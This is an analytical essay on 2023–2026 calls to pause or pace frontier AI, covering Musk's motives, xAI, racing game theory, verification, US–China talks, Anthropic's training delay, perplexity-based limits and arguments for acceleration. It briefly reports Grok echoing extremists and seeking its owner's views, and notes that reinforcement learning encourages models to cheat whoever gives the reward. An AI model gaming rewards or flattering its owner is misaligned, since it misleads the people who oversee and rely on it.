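In June 2025 Musk told an audience of young programmers in San Francisco that he had dragged his feet on AI until he realised that he could only be a spectator or a participant. His experience gives some support to this view. The governors listened to him in 2017, but Congress passed no general law on AI safety, and California's governor vetoed the bill he supported. But when he agreed with Amodei in 2026, newspapers around the world put his name in their headlines because he was one of the people who would have to slow down.

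Yet outsiders have influenced the industry. Hawking had no AI laboratory, but his warnings helped make AI safety a respectable subject for research. Musk's $10 million gift paid for such research before he owned any AI company. In early 2025 he ran a cost-cutting programme for President Trump and had easy access to the White House. That access came from his campaign donations and his friendship with the president, not from xAI. He had more ways to affect AI policy than almost anyone, so the claim that bystanders are powerless applies less to him than to most people.

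Participants gain influence only if their companies stay near the front. The Information's *Inside Musk’s First Address to Cursor* reports that Musk told the staff of Cursor, a coding company SpaceX had just bought for $60 billion, that his AI unit had fallen behind and that he was not used to losing. He would have to catch up to regain influence, and that effort is what people fear in a race.

### Would a truth-seeking AI be safer?

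Musk explained the third premise in a television interview in April 2023. He said an AI that wants to understand the universe would be unlikely to wipe people out, because they are an interesting part of it.

This does not follow. Biologists find frogs interesting but still dissect them. An AI that was curious about people might keep a few thousand of them to study and use the rest of the planet for telescopes and computers, which would teach it far more about the universe. In Hawking's analogy, dam builders who were interested in ants could still flood the anthill if they could keep one colony to study. To protect people, an AI would have to care about their lives, not just be curious about them.

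The argument for honesty is better. Musk likes to cite *2001: A Space Odyssey*, in which a ship's computer kills members of its crew after being ordered to hide the purpose of their mission. A model that truthfully reports what it has done and why is easier to supervise, because people can find its mistakes. This honesty would make any AI safer, though it would not determine the AI's goals. Every leading developer also says it wants honest models, so Musk would need to show that his company is better at producing them.

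Events at xAI since 2025 give little reason to expect Musk's company to be the first to build a truth-seeking AI, though they do not prove that such an AI is impossible. In July 2025 xAI's chatbot Grok praised Hitler in public posts. xAI apologised and blamed a change to Grok's instructions that had led it to echo extremist users. The same week, users found that Grok 4 sometimes searched for Musk's opinions before answering questions on divisive subjects. At least on those subjects, it was seeking its owner's approval. Researchers at OpenAI and Anthropic also criticised xAI for releasing Grok 4 without the safety report that other companies usually publish, though xAI published one the following month. In 2026 the AI commentator thezvi, in *On Dwarkesh Patel's 2026 Podcast With Elon Musk*, mentioned discussions of safety "or the lack thereof" at xAI.

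### Does another laboratory speed up the race?

Even if Musk were right about truth-seeking AI, founding xAI could have increased the danger. Let s be the chance that xAI reaches superintelligence first, R the risk of catastrophe from a rival's AI, and X the lower risk from xAI's. If competition adds an amount d to everyone's risk because companies hurry, the overall risk changes by

d − s(R − X)

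Suppose R is 20 per cent and X is 10 per cent, the two ends of Musk's estimate. If xAI has a one in five chance of winning, its safer design lowers the overall risk by two percentage points, and the world is better off with xAI only if the extra hurry adds less than that. If its chance is one in twenty, the design lowers the risk by only half a point, so less hurry is enough to cancel the benefit. But a company that has fallen behind may also put less pressure on its rivals, so d could be smaller.

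Nobody has measured d, but OpenAI's history suggests it is not zero. Musk helped found OpenAI as a counterweight to Google. After OpenAI released ChatGPT in November 2022, Google's managers declared an emergency and announced a competing chatbot within about ten weeks. OpenAI also needed so much money that its leaders turned to investors, and Musk sued over that change. He founded xAI in 2023, again as a counterweight, but this time as a for-profit company from the start. When OpenAI's lawyer asked him at the trial why he had not founded another nonprofit, he answered that he thought he had started one, "but they stole it".

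Russell testified as a witness for Musk's side, which paid him $5,000 an hour. He said that whichever company developed AGI first would gain a very large and growing lead, and that this "winner take all" struggle was itself a threat to humanity. His testimony supported Musk's fear of a single dominant company. It is also an argument against starting another AI company, because each new competitor gives the others more reason to rush.

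Musk's defenders can point out that advanced chips were scarce in 2023 and 2024, so every chip he bought was one a rival had to wait for. In the short run, xAI may have slowed the leading AI companies slightly. The effect would not have lasted long, because large orders encourage manufacturers to expand. And since May 2026, Musk's company has been renting chips to those same companies.

### Do the warnings serve his businesses?

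OpenAI's lawyers argued throughout the trial that Musk had sued to slow down a rival, which he denied, according to The Next Web's *Musk loses OpenAI lawsuit*. In February 2025, while the lawsuit was under way, he had offered $97.4 billion for control of OpenAI. *OpenAI Judge Pauses Trial To Probe Musk Attys On $97B Bid* (Atkins, 2026) reports that Musk's lawyers accidentally opened the door to evidence about the bid during his cross-examination. The bid suggests that Musk was interested in owning OpenAI, though he had asked that any damages go to its charitable arm rather than to himself.

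The suspicion extends to his public proposals, and it is stronger for some of them than for others.

| Date | What he asked for | His stake in AI at the time | Likely effect on his business |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2014 | Some public oversight | Small investments and Tesla's driver-assistance software | Slight cost |
| 2017 | Regulation before harm occurs | Tesla's software and donations to OpenAI | Some cost |
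| March 2023 | A six-month pause above the level of GPT-4 | xAI, newly registered and without a model | Clear gain |
| August 2024 | California's SB 1047 | xAI, training large models | Cost, shared with rivals |
| July 2026 | Early access to rivals' models | xAI, behind the leaders | Gain |
| September 2026 | Slower progress at the leading companies | xAI, behind the leaders but renting computers to them | Gain for Grok, possible loss of rent |

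The 2023 letter that Musk signed looks the most self-serving. Its pause applied only to systems more powerful than GPT-4, so it would have kept OpenAI from training a stronger model for six months while xAI hired staff and trained its first. The peer-review plan would also help a company that is behind, because the company would see its rivals' best work a week or two before the public did.

The best reply to the claim that Musk warns about AI to help xAI is that his warnings are much older than the company. He was already making them in 2014, nine years before he founded xAI, when he had no AI laboratory to protect. He also gave about $38 million to OpenAI as a nonprofit and received no shares in return. In 2024 he backed a bill that bigger competitors opposed, even though it would have applied to xAI's own models.

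This reply works for Musk's warnings but less well for his proposed remedies. He can sincerely believe that AI may kill everyone and still prefer the precautions that hurt his rivals most. The danger doesn't depend on his motives either, and Hawking, who had no commercial stake in AI, described much the same one. Musk's interests matter more when judging whether a particular pause or review would work as he says.

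After the September endorsements, David Sacks, a technology investor and former Trump official, dared OpenAI and Anthropic to slow down without waiting for the government. Otherwise, he said, people would know they were making "another bid for regulatory capture", meaning an attempt to get rules written in their own favour. Sacks did not name Musk, but the test applies to Musk too. It is a harsh test, since a company that slows down alone may lose its place to a less careful one.

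Musk now has more to lose from a slowdown than he did in 2023, because if the leading AI companies trained less, they would need fewer of his computers. Anthropic's payments alone would come to about $37 billion a year, and it can cancel its agreements at 90 days' notice once their initial terms end in January and March 2027. SpaceX's AI division already brings in more than half of the company's revenue.

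## What a pause would stop, and who would have to agree

When Musk wrote "Dario is right" in September 2026, he endorsed the latest in a series of public calls to slow AI down that began in March 2023. Some of these calls asked companies to immediately stop training their largest models, while others asked only for the means to slow down later. All of them faced the problem that a company or country that slows down alone may fall behind.

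### From a six-month pause to a ban

In March 2023 the Future of Life Institute published *Pause Giant AI Experiments*, a letter that Musk signed and Kurzweil declined to sign. The signers asked all AI laboratories to immediately stop training systems more powerful than GPT-4 for at least six months. Other AI research could continue. They wanted the pause to cover every important developer and to be verifiable by outsiders. If the laboratories did not agree quickly, the signers wanted governments to impose a moratorium. During the pause, the laboratories would write shared safety rules with outside experts, and independent auditors would check that the laboratories followed them.

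No leading laboratory announced a pause in response. Sam Altman, the head of OpenAI, said in April that the company was not training GPT-5 and would not do so for some time. He also complained that the letter lacked technical detail about where a pause was needed. OpenAI may have done roughly what the signers asked for a while, but nobody outside the company could tell a pause from the ordinary gap between two training runs, and the company could end a pause at any time.

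Altman, Dario Amodei of Anthropic and Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind had not signed the March letter, but in May 2023 they signed the Center for AI Safety's one-sentence statement on the risk of extinction, as did Bill Gates. The statement did not call for a slowdown, so the three company heads could agree with it and continue training models.

The Future of Life Institute's *Statement on Superintelligence*, published in October 2025, went much further than either text. It called for a prohibition on developing superintelligence until there was strong public support and broad scientific consensus that people could do it "safely and controllably". Party loyalty is unlikely to explain the signatures, because the signers agree on so little else. They included the AI pioneers Geoffrey Hinton and Yoshua Bengio, Donald Trump's former strategist Steve Bannon, Barack Obama's former national security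 adviser Susan Rice, Prince Harry, and Paolo Benanti, a friar who has advised the Vatican on AI.

The prohibition would have no end date, but it would cover only superintelligence, which would leave most of the industry unaffected. That limit would be hard to apply because developers often find out what a model can do only after they have trained it, so a regulator would have to decide in advance which training runs might produce superintelligence. The statement also does not specify how to measure public support, and a referendum and an opinion poll could give different results.

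### The statements of 2026

Anthropic's June 2026 report *When AI builds itself* favoured having an option to pause. Having that option would not by itself slow AI development, and at the time nobody had the means to pause the whole industry. The following month, staff at competing AI companies asked the US government to help create those means.

Their statement, *Pacing the Frontier* (2026), calls for the United States to support an international effort to develop the "technical and governance tools" needed to control the pace of automated AI development. When it was published, 1,171 employees had signed it, including Amodei, OpenAI's chief scientist Jakub Pachocki and Meta's chief scientist Shengjia Zhao. A security incident at OpenAI that month had alarmed many people in the industry. Nolan (2026) points out in *More than 1,200 AI workers are asking for Washington's help* that the signers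 still did not ask any company to slow down yet.

The signers disagreed about what should come next. Peter Wildeford of the AI Policy Network told Nolan that the ones he had spoken to "don't want a pause". But Leo Gao of OpenAI wrote beside his signature that people must coordinate to slow the race if they are to survive. When *Pacing the Frontier* had 1,386 signatures, Ilya Sutskever, one of OpenAI's founders, warned in a comment on it that the plan would work only internationally and that a bad version could make things worse.

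On 12 September, Amodei asked for an actual slowdown. In *We Must Pace the Frontier* (Amodei, 2026), he gave two reasons for changing his mind. He wrote that AI had been advancing drastically faster since about the summer, mainly because it was helping to build its own successors (recursive self-improvement). The incident at OpenAI had also convinced him that more capable systems behaving in a similar way could do enormous damage within six to twelve months.

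His plan has three steps:

1. Each leading company gives outside evaluators the same kind of continuing access that employees have. They check its training methods as well as its finished models, and report incidents.
2. Companies in democratic countries agree on safety standards and on limits to the rate of progress, with help from their governments where the law gets in the way.
3. Democratic governments seek an agreement with authoritarian ones, as far as they can verify it.

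Anthropic committed to taking the first step without waiting for anyone else. Amodei stressed that pacing "does not mean halting model training or technical progress".

He thought a pause had made little sense in 2023, because researchers would not have known what to do with the extra time. The models of the day were too weak to deceive people or act coherently on their own, and studying them for those dangers would have been like studying human psychology through experiments on bacteria. This is a fair point about laboratory research, but the March 2023 letter also called for time to set up audits and government oversight, which don't require a dangerous model to study. More than three years later, the staff statement still described the tools for slowing the industry as missing.

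Altman replied within hours. *Pacing the frontier* (Reece, 2026) reproduces his message, in which he agreed on the need to pace the frontier, said OpenAI had been discussing it for weeks, and promised to give independent evaluators the same access. Hassabis also agreed that day, according to *‘All Together Now’ in AI* (Parekh, 2026). A Google researcher who signed the July statement had already listed him among the leaders who publicly supported being able to slow down. Jensen Huang, whose company Nvidia sells most of the chips, had disagreed two days earlier.

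The table sets out what each statement would do.

| Statement | What slows | For how long | What sets it off | Who enforces it |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| March 2023 letter | Training of systems more powerful than GPT-4 | At least six months | Nothing further; it starts at once | Companies, or governments if companies refuse |
| May 2023 sentence | Nothing | – | – | – |
| October 2025 statement | Development of superintelligence | Until scientists broadly agree that it is safe and the public strongly supports it | Nothing further; it starts at once | Governments, by implication |
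| June 2026 Anthropic report | Nothing yet | Open | A later decision to use the option | Nobody yet |
| July 2026 staff statement | Nothing yet; later, automated AI development | Open | A later decision that safeguards need more time | Nobody yet; the signers want governments to develop the tools |
| September 2026 essay by Amodei | The rate at which models improve | No fixed period; he hopes to gain a year or two | Faster self-improvement and the July incident | Outside evaluators, then governments |

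### Why no company slows alone

According to the July statement, each company and country is under "intense competitive pressure" not to slow down unilaterally. A simple game shows how this pressure can lead everyone to race even when they would all prefer to go slower. Suppose two companies each decide whether to slow down or race. The scores below combine profit, influence and safety, and higher is better. Company A's score comes first.

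| | B slows | B races |
|---|---|---|
| **A slows** | 3, 3 | 0, 4 |
| **A races** | 4, 0 | 1, 1 |

If company B slows, company A gets 3 by slowing and 4 by racing. If B races, A gets 0 by slowing and 1 by racing. A therefore does better by racing whatever B does, and B can reason the same way. Both race and get 1 each, although they could have had 3 each if both had slowed. Game theorists call this a prisoner's dilemma, and it can arise even if neither company is greedy or careless.

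The result depends on the scores, which are open to dispute. Someone who believes that a rushed superintelligence would kill everyone, including its makers, would not give 4 to the company that races alone. If that score falls to 2, each company does best by matching its rival, whether the rival slows or races. Assurance that the other company will slow then matters more than punishment for racing.

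Amodei has long hoped to change the scores in another way. *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (Amodei, 2026) describes a "Race to the Top" in which careful companies attract better staff and customers. He asks new recruits to tell the companies they turned down which of Anthropic's safety practices attracted them, and says that rivals then become much more interested in those practices. In the game, a careful company's better reputation would have to be worth more than 1 point to make slowing the better choice. The gain in reputation may well outweigh the sacrifice for a small practice, such as publishing a safety report, but a long delay in training is a far greater sacrifice. Amodei also admits that staying in front, which gives Anthropic more influence over its rivals, speeds up the whole field.

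### How verification and penalties change the choice

Suppose a regulator catches a company that races with probability q and imposes a penalty worth f points. Racing now loses qf points on average. A company facing a slow rival compares 3 with 4 − qf, and a company facing a racing rival compares 0 with 1 − qf. In both cases, slowing is better if

qf > 1

A penalty of 2 points is enough if the regulator catches 80 per cent of offenders, because the average loss is then 1.6 points, but not if it catches only 40 per cent, which lowers the average loss to 0.8. In this version of the game, even perfect detection has no effect without a penalty, because the average loss, qf, is then zero.

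Karpf makes much the same complaint about Amodei's evaluators, whom Amodei compares with the government supervisors who work inside some banks. Karpf argues in *Okay, But Who Should Pace the Frontier?* (2026) that those supervisors have an effect only because the government can impose serious penalties. An evaluator who finds that Anthropic has broken a promise can report it and perhaps embarrass the company, but cannot impose a fine or stop a training run.

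Even without a regulator, verification can help if companies respond to what they learn. Suppose they earn these scores every month, and each will slow only as long as the other does. A company that secretly races gains 1 extra point a month until its rival finds out. After that both race, and the company that cheated earns 2 points a month less than if it had kept the agreement. If the rival finds out quickly, cheating therefore loses more points than it gains.

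How quickly rivals must discover cheating depends on how soon the race might end for good, for instance because one company has built a superintelligence. If the race has a 10 per cent chance of ending each month, cheating is not worthwhile as long as rivals discover it within ten months. If the chance is 30 per cent, they have only three months. Inspections that would have been frequent enough in 2023 may come too late once AI does much of the research.

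### The United States and China

Two governments can be in the same position as two companies, except that no authority can fine the United States and China. Congress could pass a law that punishes both OpenAI and Anthropic, but each government would have to threaten the other with trade restrictions or a return to racing. Their agreement would therefore depend heavily on how quickly each could detect cheating.

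Amodei wants the United States to seek an agreement with China while keeping its controls on exports of advanced chips. He regards stopping or pausing AI as infeasible and undesirable, partly because authoritarian states might then build it first. *Amodei Declares That Pretraining Is Paused For Six Weeks* (StanislavKrym, 2026) quotes a passage from his second essay in which he puts American models rarely more than six to twelve months ahead of Chinese ones. In September he had hoped to gain a year or two for safety research. Slowing down for that long would use up the whole American lead, unless China slowed down too or the export controls held China back.

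The AI Futures Project, a forecasting group, thinks even two years is far too short. Lifland (2026) writes in *Reacting to Dario’s “We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2”* that making the risk very small would take many years of slowdown, which would probably require coordination with China. The group wants AI research and development to pause as soon as possible, to gain time and to show China that the United States is serious. If negotiations failed and China was determined to race, American companies would resume as slowly as they could without losing.

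In the game, this plan means accepting a payoff of 0 for a short time in the hope of reaching 3. The gamble makes sense if China would respond to a pause by pausing too, and if the United States could catch up again after a failed negotiation. A country six months ahead can risk waiting perhaps a few months for a response. If Chinese developers learn partly by studying American models, an American pause would also slow China somewhat, and the lead would last longer.

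Other critics doubt the lead matters as much as Amodei thinks. Bauschard (2026), in *The Race to What?*, agrees that the United States cannot simply stop while China continues. But he asks how a small advantage in AI models would turn into military domination, when manufacturing, energy and alliances also count. He also asks why anyone should assume the United States would still control an AI powerful enough to make those things irrelevant. If he is right, the country that races alone gains less than 4 and the slower one loses less than the table suggests, so an agreement should be easier to reach.

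In late September, the two governments agreed to hold talks on the risks and benefits of AI and to open a channel for reporting incidents. *U.S. And China Vow Greater Cooperation On AI* (2026) quotes both sides' announcements, which planned the next talks for November. The American text uses the term "Super Intelligence", President Trump's preferred name for AI in general. The governments also agreed to speed up work on military crisis communications, according to ABC News' *China and the US agree to set up a new AI safety channel* (2026). The incident channel could keep one country from mistaking the other's accident for an attack, but it would not let either inspect the other's data centres, and the announcements set no limit on training.

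### What Anthropic slowed down

News outlets reported in early September 2026 that Anthropic had paused part of its training. Amodei announced a larger step on 30 November. The company had delayed pretraining its next model by at least six weeks, from November to January. Pretraining is the long computing run in which a model learns from huge amounts of text. Amodei wanted time to improve the model's alignment, meaning how well its behaviour matches what people intend, and to protect it better against theft. He said that no incident had prompted the delay.

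Rojas (2026), in *Anthropic delays next frontier Claude model pretraining to January*, reports that Anthropic also moved more than 100 technical employees from work on stronger models to projects such as alignment. Anthropic will extend the delay if it is not satisfied with its progress by January, according to Faisal (2026), in *Anthropic Delays Its Next AI Model by Six Weeks*. The staff transfer could matter more than the length of the delay, because those employees would otherwise have spent the six weeks preparing a better training run.

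Amodei called a six-week delay very substantial in a race where the leading American companies are rarely more than a few months apart. The AI Futures Project modelled the worldwide effect and estimated that the delay would postpone dangerous capabilities by a median of only 2 to 3 days. Both judgments can be right, because a company can lose much of its lead while its competitors carry on and its own smaller experiments continue, so that dangerous capabilities arrive at almost the same time. Investors did not seem worried, and Anthropic's shares rose about 8 per cent in early trading on the day of the announcement.

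Anthropic also adopted a 14-day wait between training a model that advances the state of the art and using that model for research on making future models more capable. Amodei wants the law to require a wait of 60 to 90 days, according to a Reuters report that Parekh cites.

The mathematician Olle Häggström finds a 14-day wait so inadequate that he is almost speechless. In an earlier post, he compared the AI industry to a driver in thick fog near the Grand Canyon who needs to stop, and Amodei's plan to slowing from 90 kilometres an hour to 50. In *Dario Amodei quantifies how much Anthropic is willing to pace the frontier* (Häggström, 2026), he revises the 50 to 85. He supposes that six more generations of Claude might follow once self-improvement takes off. Six 14-day waits would total 84 days, while six waits under the law Amodei proposes would total 360 to 540 days, close to the year or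 two Amodei hoped to gain.

Unlike a single delay, a fixed waiting period for each new generation of AI has more effect as development gets faster. If a company needs 90 days to produce each generation, a 14-day wait makes the cycle about 16 per cent longer. If AI cuts the work to 14 days, the same wait doubles the cycle. Gates's robot tax, by contrast, has less effect as machines improve faster. The waiting period is still easy to weaken, because a company can keep using its previous model for research during the wait, and that model may be almost as good.

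### OpenAI's limits and the measure behind them

On the same day as Amodei's announcement, Altman and OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, proposed that laboratories agree on limits to how far AI may exceed human ability. A company could pass each limit only after showing that its safeguards were adequate, and the limits would change over time. They said they would rather never build superintelligence than give up human control, according to The Next Web's *OpenAI wants limits on how much smarter than people AI can get* (2026). Unlike a six-month pause, this plan would hold a company back until it met that condition. The plan needs a way to measure a model's capability, and Pachocki suggested perplexity.

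Perplexity measures how well a model predicts text. The model reads a passage one piece at a time and gives a probability to every possible next piece. If it gave the pieces that actually came next the probabilities p₁, p₂ and so on up to p_N, its perplexity is

(p₁ × p₂ × … × p_N)^(−1/N)

If a model gives the three pieces of a passage probabilities of 1/2, 1/4 and 1/8, their product is 1/64, and the perplexity is the cube root of 64, which is 4. On average, the model was as uncertain as if it were choosing among four equally likely pieces. Better models have lower perplexity, so a limit on capability would forbid models with a perplexity below a certain number.

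The measure is easy to calculate, requires no human judge, and usually improves smoothly as companies train larger models on more text, so a regulator could predict roughly when a planned model would reach the limit. It is less suited to comparing AI with people. Shlegeris and colleagues found in 2022 that even fairly small language models predicted the next piece of internet text better than people did, although those models could do very little useful work.

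Jared Kaplan, Anthropic's chief science officer, published Anthropic's perplexity figures on 4 December and offered to work with OpenAI on the problem. In Anthropic's *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier* (2026), he also objected that perplexity misses much of what makes a model capable, that companies could easily manipulate it, and that a limit would push them towards more reinforcement learning. Kaplan helped discover how predictably this kind of score improves with computing power, so he has no obvious reason to undervalue it.

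Much of his concern is about reinforcement learning, a stage of training in which a model attempts tasks and gets a reward when it succeeds. A model can learn this way to write a large program or work for days with other software, while hardly improving at predicting ordinary text. Two models could therefore have the same perplexity but very different abilities. A company that had reached the limit could keep using this method to make its model more dangerous. The method also encourages models to cheat the person or program that gives the reward.

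A company could easily manipulate a model's perplexity. If the model gives the correct next word a probability of 0.8 every time, its perplexity is 1.25. The company could add a step that spreads the probabilities out, so that the correct word gets only 0.5. The perplexity would rise to 2 and the model would look weaker, though its first choices would not change. An inspector with access to the original model could detect this, so OpenAI's limits would need something like the evaluators in Amodei's plan. They would also need other tests, such as tests of hacking or AI research, to catch abilities that perplexity does not reflect.

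### Do the letters distract from present harms?

A few days after the March 2023 letter appeared, the AI researcher Timnit Gebru responded with Emily Bender, Angelina McMillan-Major and Margaret Mitchell. The letter had cited their paper on large language models, *On the Dangers of Stochastic Parrots*. Their *Statement from the listed authors of Stochastic Parrots on the “AI pause” letter* (2023) objected that the letter's signers worried about imaginary digital minds and neglected harms that companies were already causing: the exploitation of workers, the taking of data on a huge scale, the spread of synthetic media and the concentration of power in a few hands. The four wanted laws requiring companies to disclose their training data and label what their machines produced.

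The letter's signers had asked for some of the same things, including labels for synthetic media and legal liability for harm caused by AI. The two groups disagreed more about what to fear than about remedies. But most of the publicity went to the six-month pause in training, which would have done nothing for workers or writers whom existing models had already harmed.

Hoes and Gilardi tested whether warnings of catastrophe make people care less about present harms. In *Existential risk narratives about AI do not distract from its immediate harms* (2025), they showed more than 10,000 people in the United States and Britain different headlines about AI. Headlines about existential risk made readers more worried about catastrophe but did not reduce their concern about problems such as bias and misinformation. This is good evidence against the claim that such warnings distract the public. But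 legislators have limited time, and a parliament that spends a session on superintelligence may not get round to a law on training data.

### Do they serve the companies that are ahead?

A rule can favour different companies depending on what it limits. The pause proposed in the March 2023 letter would have helped OpenAI's rivals, including Musk's xAI, catch up. A limit on everyone's rate of progress tends to keep companies in their current order, which suits the leader. Karpf (2026) writes in *Who Should Pace the Frontier?* that Anthropic was the leader by September 2026, and notes that it was preparing to sell shares to the public when its head called for slower progress. Trent (2026) writes in *Pace the Frontier, Own the Referee* that the word "frontier" sounds like statesmanship and "functions like a moat".

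The suspicion is reasonable, but during a pause a leading company would also lose the chance to extend its lead. Many of the July signers worked for companies that were behind, and had nothing obvious to gain from freezing the companies' ranking. Karpf agrees with Amodei that commercial competition makes the dangers worse, and concludes that the industry should not regulate itself. By November Amodei was also warning that no one should trust big technology companies to regulate themselves (Stanton, 2026, *Anthropic CEO names 5 principles for AI rules as Democrats eye oversight*).

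American antitrust law makes the problem harder, because rivals who agree to hold back their products may be breaking it. Amodei therefore wants government support for some kinds of coordination. Hanley and Rao (2026), in *How to Govern the Pacing of the AI Frontier*, call the industry's request for an antitrust exemption "a ruse". An exemption could shelter agreements on prices or wages as well as on safety. A law that set the pace directly would avoid this risk, because companies would be obeying the government instead of making a private deal.

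### Could anyone enforce a pause?

The American government has shown that it can quickly stop the release of a model. In June 2026 it used export controls to take Anthropic's two best models off the market for about twenty days, then forced OpenAI to delay the full release of GPT-5.6. Those orders did not stop either company from training stronger models for its own use. A pause in training would need inspectors inside the companies and a law defining what they should look for.

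No such law was close in 2026, and President Trump rejected a slowdown. On 29 September he and six companies instead signed an accord on internal controls, audits and oversight by company boards. The accord is voluntary, Mascellino (2026) reports in *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord*. Basu (2026), in *Trump's AI "constitution" crowns day of accelerating ambition*, summed up its terms as "Press ahead, project optimism and police yourselves." Amodei was more positive, because the accord recommended steps similar to his embedded evaluators. In the game, though, a company that leaves a voluntary accord faces no penalty.

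Democrats take control of Congress in January 2027 and may pass a stricter law, although Trump could veto it. The slow pace of lawmaking is another difficulty. In *Policy on the AI Exponential*, Amodei compares political institutions with Treebeard, the talking tree in *The Lord of the Rings* who needs a whole day to say hello. If a law took two years to pass, several generations of models would come out first.

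A ban on training runs above a certain size would be much easier for inspectors to check than the ban on biological weapons, which the Soviet Union secretly broke. The data centres that train the largest models use as much electricity as a town and are hard to hide from satellites.

But a limit on size would become less effective as researchers found more efficient methods. *Algorithmic progress in language models* (Ho et al., 2024) estimated that the computing power needed to reach a given level of performance had been halving about every eight months. At that rate, a company could match a forbidden model with one-eighth of the chips after two years. A government could keep lowering the limit, but it would then have to watch many more data centres, including ordinary ones. It could also restrict the research itself, as the AI Futures Project proposes, but much of that research is done in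 small experiments that look from outside like any other computer work.

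## The case for going faster

Some technologists and politicians would oppose a pause even if governments could enforce one, because they think going slowly is more dangerous than going fast. The venture capitalist Marc Andreessen argues that delay causes deaths. President Trump and his officials fear that China will win if the United States slows down. Mark Zuckerberg, the head of Meta, argues that restrictions would concentrate control of AI, and the investor Peter Thiel considers stagnation a greater danger than AI. These arguments support different policies. Zuckerberg's is a reason to release models widely, for example, while Trump's is a reason to keep the best ones away from China.

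### Delay costs lives

Marc Andreessen co-founded the early web company Netscape and later the investment firm Andreessen Horowitz, which has invested in OpenAI and xAI. In *The Techno-Optimist Manifesto*, Andreessen (2023) wrote that "any deceleration of AI will cost lives", and called deaths that AI could have prevented "a form of murder". He expected AI to prevent deaths from car crashes, pandemics and friendly fire. He argued for accelerationism, which he defined as the "conscious and deliberate propulsion of technological development", to keep Kurzweil's law of accelerating returns working.

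Andreessen's best example of caution causing deaths is nuclear power. He blames the precautionary principle for stopping the United States from building the thousand reactors President Nixon called for. Smoke from coal and oil has killed far more people than reactor accidents have, so caution probably did lead to more deaths in this case. But Andreessen's opponents fear that AI could kill everyone, which no reactor accident could do.

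Andreessen gives no estimate of that danger. He lists "existential risk" as one of the names for what he calls a sixty-year "demoralization campaign" against technology. He also denies being a utopian or having a political philosophy, but Meyer (2023) disputes both denials in *Marc Andreessen's 'Techno-Optimist Manifesto' is both political and utopian, despite his denials*. In August 2025, Andreessen's firm helped launch Leading the Future, a campaign group with more than $100 million to spend against politicians who favour strict AI laws. Another early backer was OpenAI's Greg Brockman, who later joined Altman in proposing limits on AI.

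If delaying a cure is murder, then releasing an AI that kills people must be at least as bad. Even a 1 per cent chance of killing everyone means more expected deaths than the world has from all causes in a year. Andreessen's argument therefore depends on how many deaths a delay would cause and how many it might prevent.

### Counting the lives

About 63 million people died in 2025, according to Our World in Data, out of a population that Statistics Times' *Demographics of World* (2025) puts at 8.23 billion. Let D be the number of deaths a year, N the number of people alive, and f the share of deaths that advanced AI would prevent. A year's delay costs fD lives. If the delay lowers the chance of human extinction by Δ, it saves ΔN lives on average. It therefore saves more lives than it costs if

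Δ > fD/N

If AI would prevent every death, f is 1 and the threshold is 63 million divided by 8.23 billion, or 0.77 per cent. A year's delay would then be worth it if it reduced the chance of extinction from 10 per cent to 9 per cent, but not if it reduced the chance only to 9.5 per cent.

No AI could prevent every death as soon as it arrived, because doctors would still have to test treatments and factories would have to make them. If an AI prevented a tenth of deaths, the threshold would fall to 0.077 points.

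The threshold falls much further if future generations count. About 132 million babies are born each year. If that rate continued for a million years, 132 trillion people would be born, and extinction now would prevent all of those births.

| Deaths AI would prevent | Whose lives count | Cut in extinction risk that justifies a year's delay |
|---|---|---|
| All | People alive now | 0.77 percentage points |
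| One in ten | People alive now | 0.077 points |
| All | Also everyone born in the next million years | 0.00005 points, or 1 in 2 million |
| One in ten | Also everyone born in the next million years | 0.000005 points, or 1 in 20 million |

The philosopher Nick Bostrom took this reasoning to its limit in his 2003 paper *Astronomical Waste*. Galaxies last for billions of years, so people could spread through space and live there for that long. One per cent of a billion years is ten million years, so Bostrom concluded that, for someone who wants as many good lives as possible, lowering the risk of extinction by one percentage point would be worth a delay of more than ten million years.

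Many people reject that aim because they think that morality requires helping people who exist and that someone who is never born loses nothing. On this view, only the first two rows of the table matter, and Andreessen's argument could well succeed.

The deaths caused by a delay would also come later than the calculation implies. If cures arrive a year late, those deaths are the ones in the last year before the cures. Statistics Times' *World death and birth rate* (2026) reports that the United Nations expects about 74 million deaths in 2035, or 8.3 per thousand people. A delay that moved the cures from 2035 to 2036 would need to cut the risk by up to 0.83 percentage points to offset those deaths.

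Nobody can measure how much a delay would reduce the risk of extinction, and it won't reduce the risk unless researchers use the time well. But a short delay needs to reduce the risk only slightly to be worthwhile. The AI Futures Project estimated that Anthropic's six-week delay in training would postpone dangerous capabilities by two to three days. If it postpones cures by the same amount, it has to lower the risk by only about 0.005 percentage points.

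### Bostrom's later work on timing

Bostrom returned to the question from the point of view of people alive today. In *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence*, Bostrom (2026) compares building superintelligence to risky heart surgery for a patient who will otherwise die. He assumes that people now have an average of 40 years left, and that a superintelligence which did not kill them could extend this to 1,400 years by keeping everyone as healthy as a 20-year-old. If the only choice is between launching it immediately and never, and x is the chance that it kills everyone, people can expect longer lives with it if

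(1 − x) × 1,400 > 40

This is true for any risk below about 97 per cent. If superintelligence added only 20 years, the highest acceptable risk would fall to about 33 per cent.

People can also wait while researchers make the technology safer. Bostrom calculates the best delay, t, as

t = (1/r) × ln[p(m₀ + r)/(m₀ − m₁)]

Here p is the risk of launching today, r is the rate at which research reduces it, and m₀ and m₁ are yearly death rates before and after a successful launch. If research removes a tenth of the remaining risk each year, the best delay is about eight months when the risk starts at 20 per cent and more than nine years when it starts at 50 per cent. At 5 per cent, he would launch immediately.

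These results depend heavily on m₀, the annual death rate, which he sets at 2.5 per cent because a constant rate at that level gives people an average of 40 more years. But most people alive now are fairly young and will die decades from now. In his model about 200 million people die in the first year, whereas the 170,000 deaths a day that he cites elsewhere in the paper come to 62 million a year. With the actual rate of 0.77 per cent, his formula gives an optimal wait of about eleven years instead of eight months. The rate would rise as people aged, which would shorten the wait a little, but it would still be years. In an online introduction to *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence*, Bostrom advised readers not to fixate on the specific numbers.

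The best delay also differs from person to person. A healthy 20-year-old has less than a one in a thousand chance of dying in the next year, so even a tiny improvement in safety makes a year's wait worthwhile. For an 80-year-old with a 5 per cent chance of dying, the risk from AI would have to fall by about 5 percentage points. Bostrom thinks old, sick and poor people should generally prefer an earlier launch, and governments that prioritize the worst off should therefore wait less.

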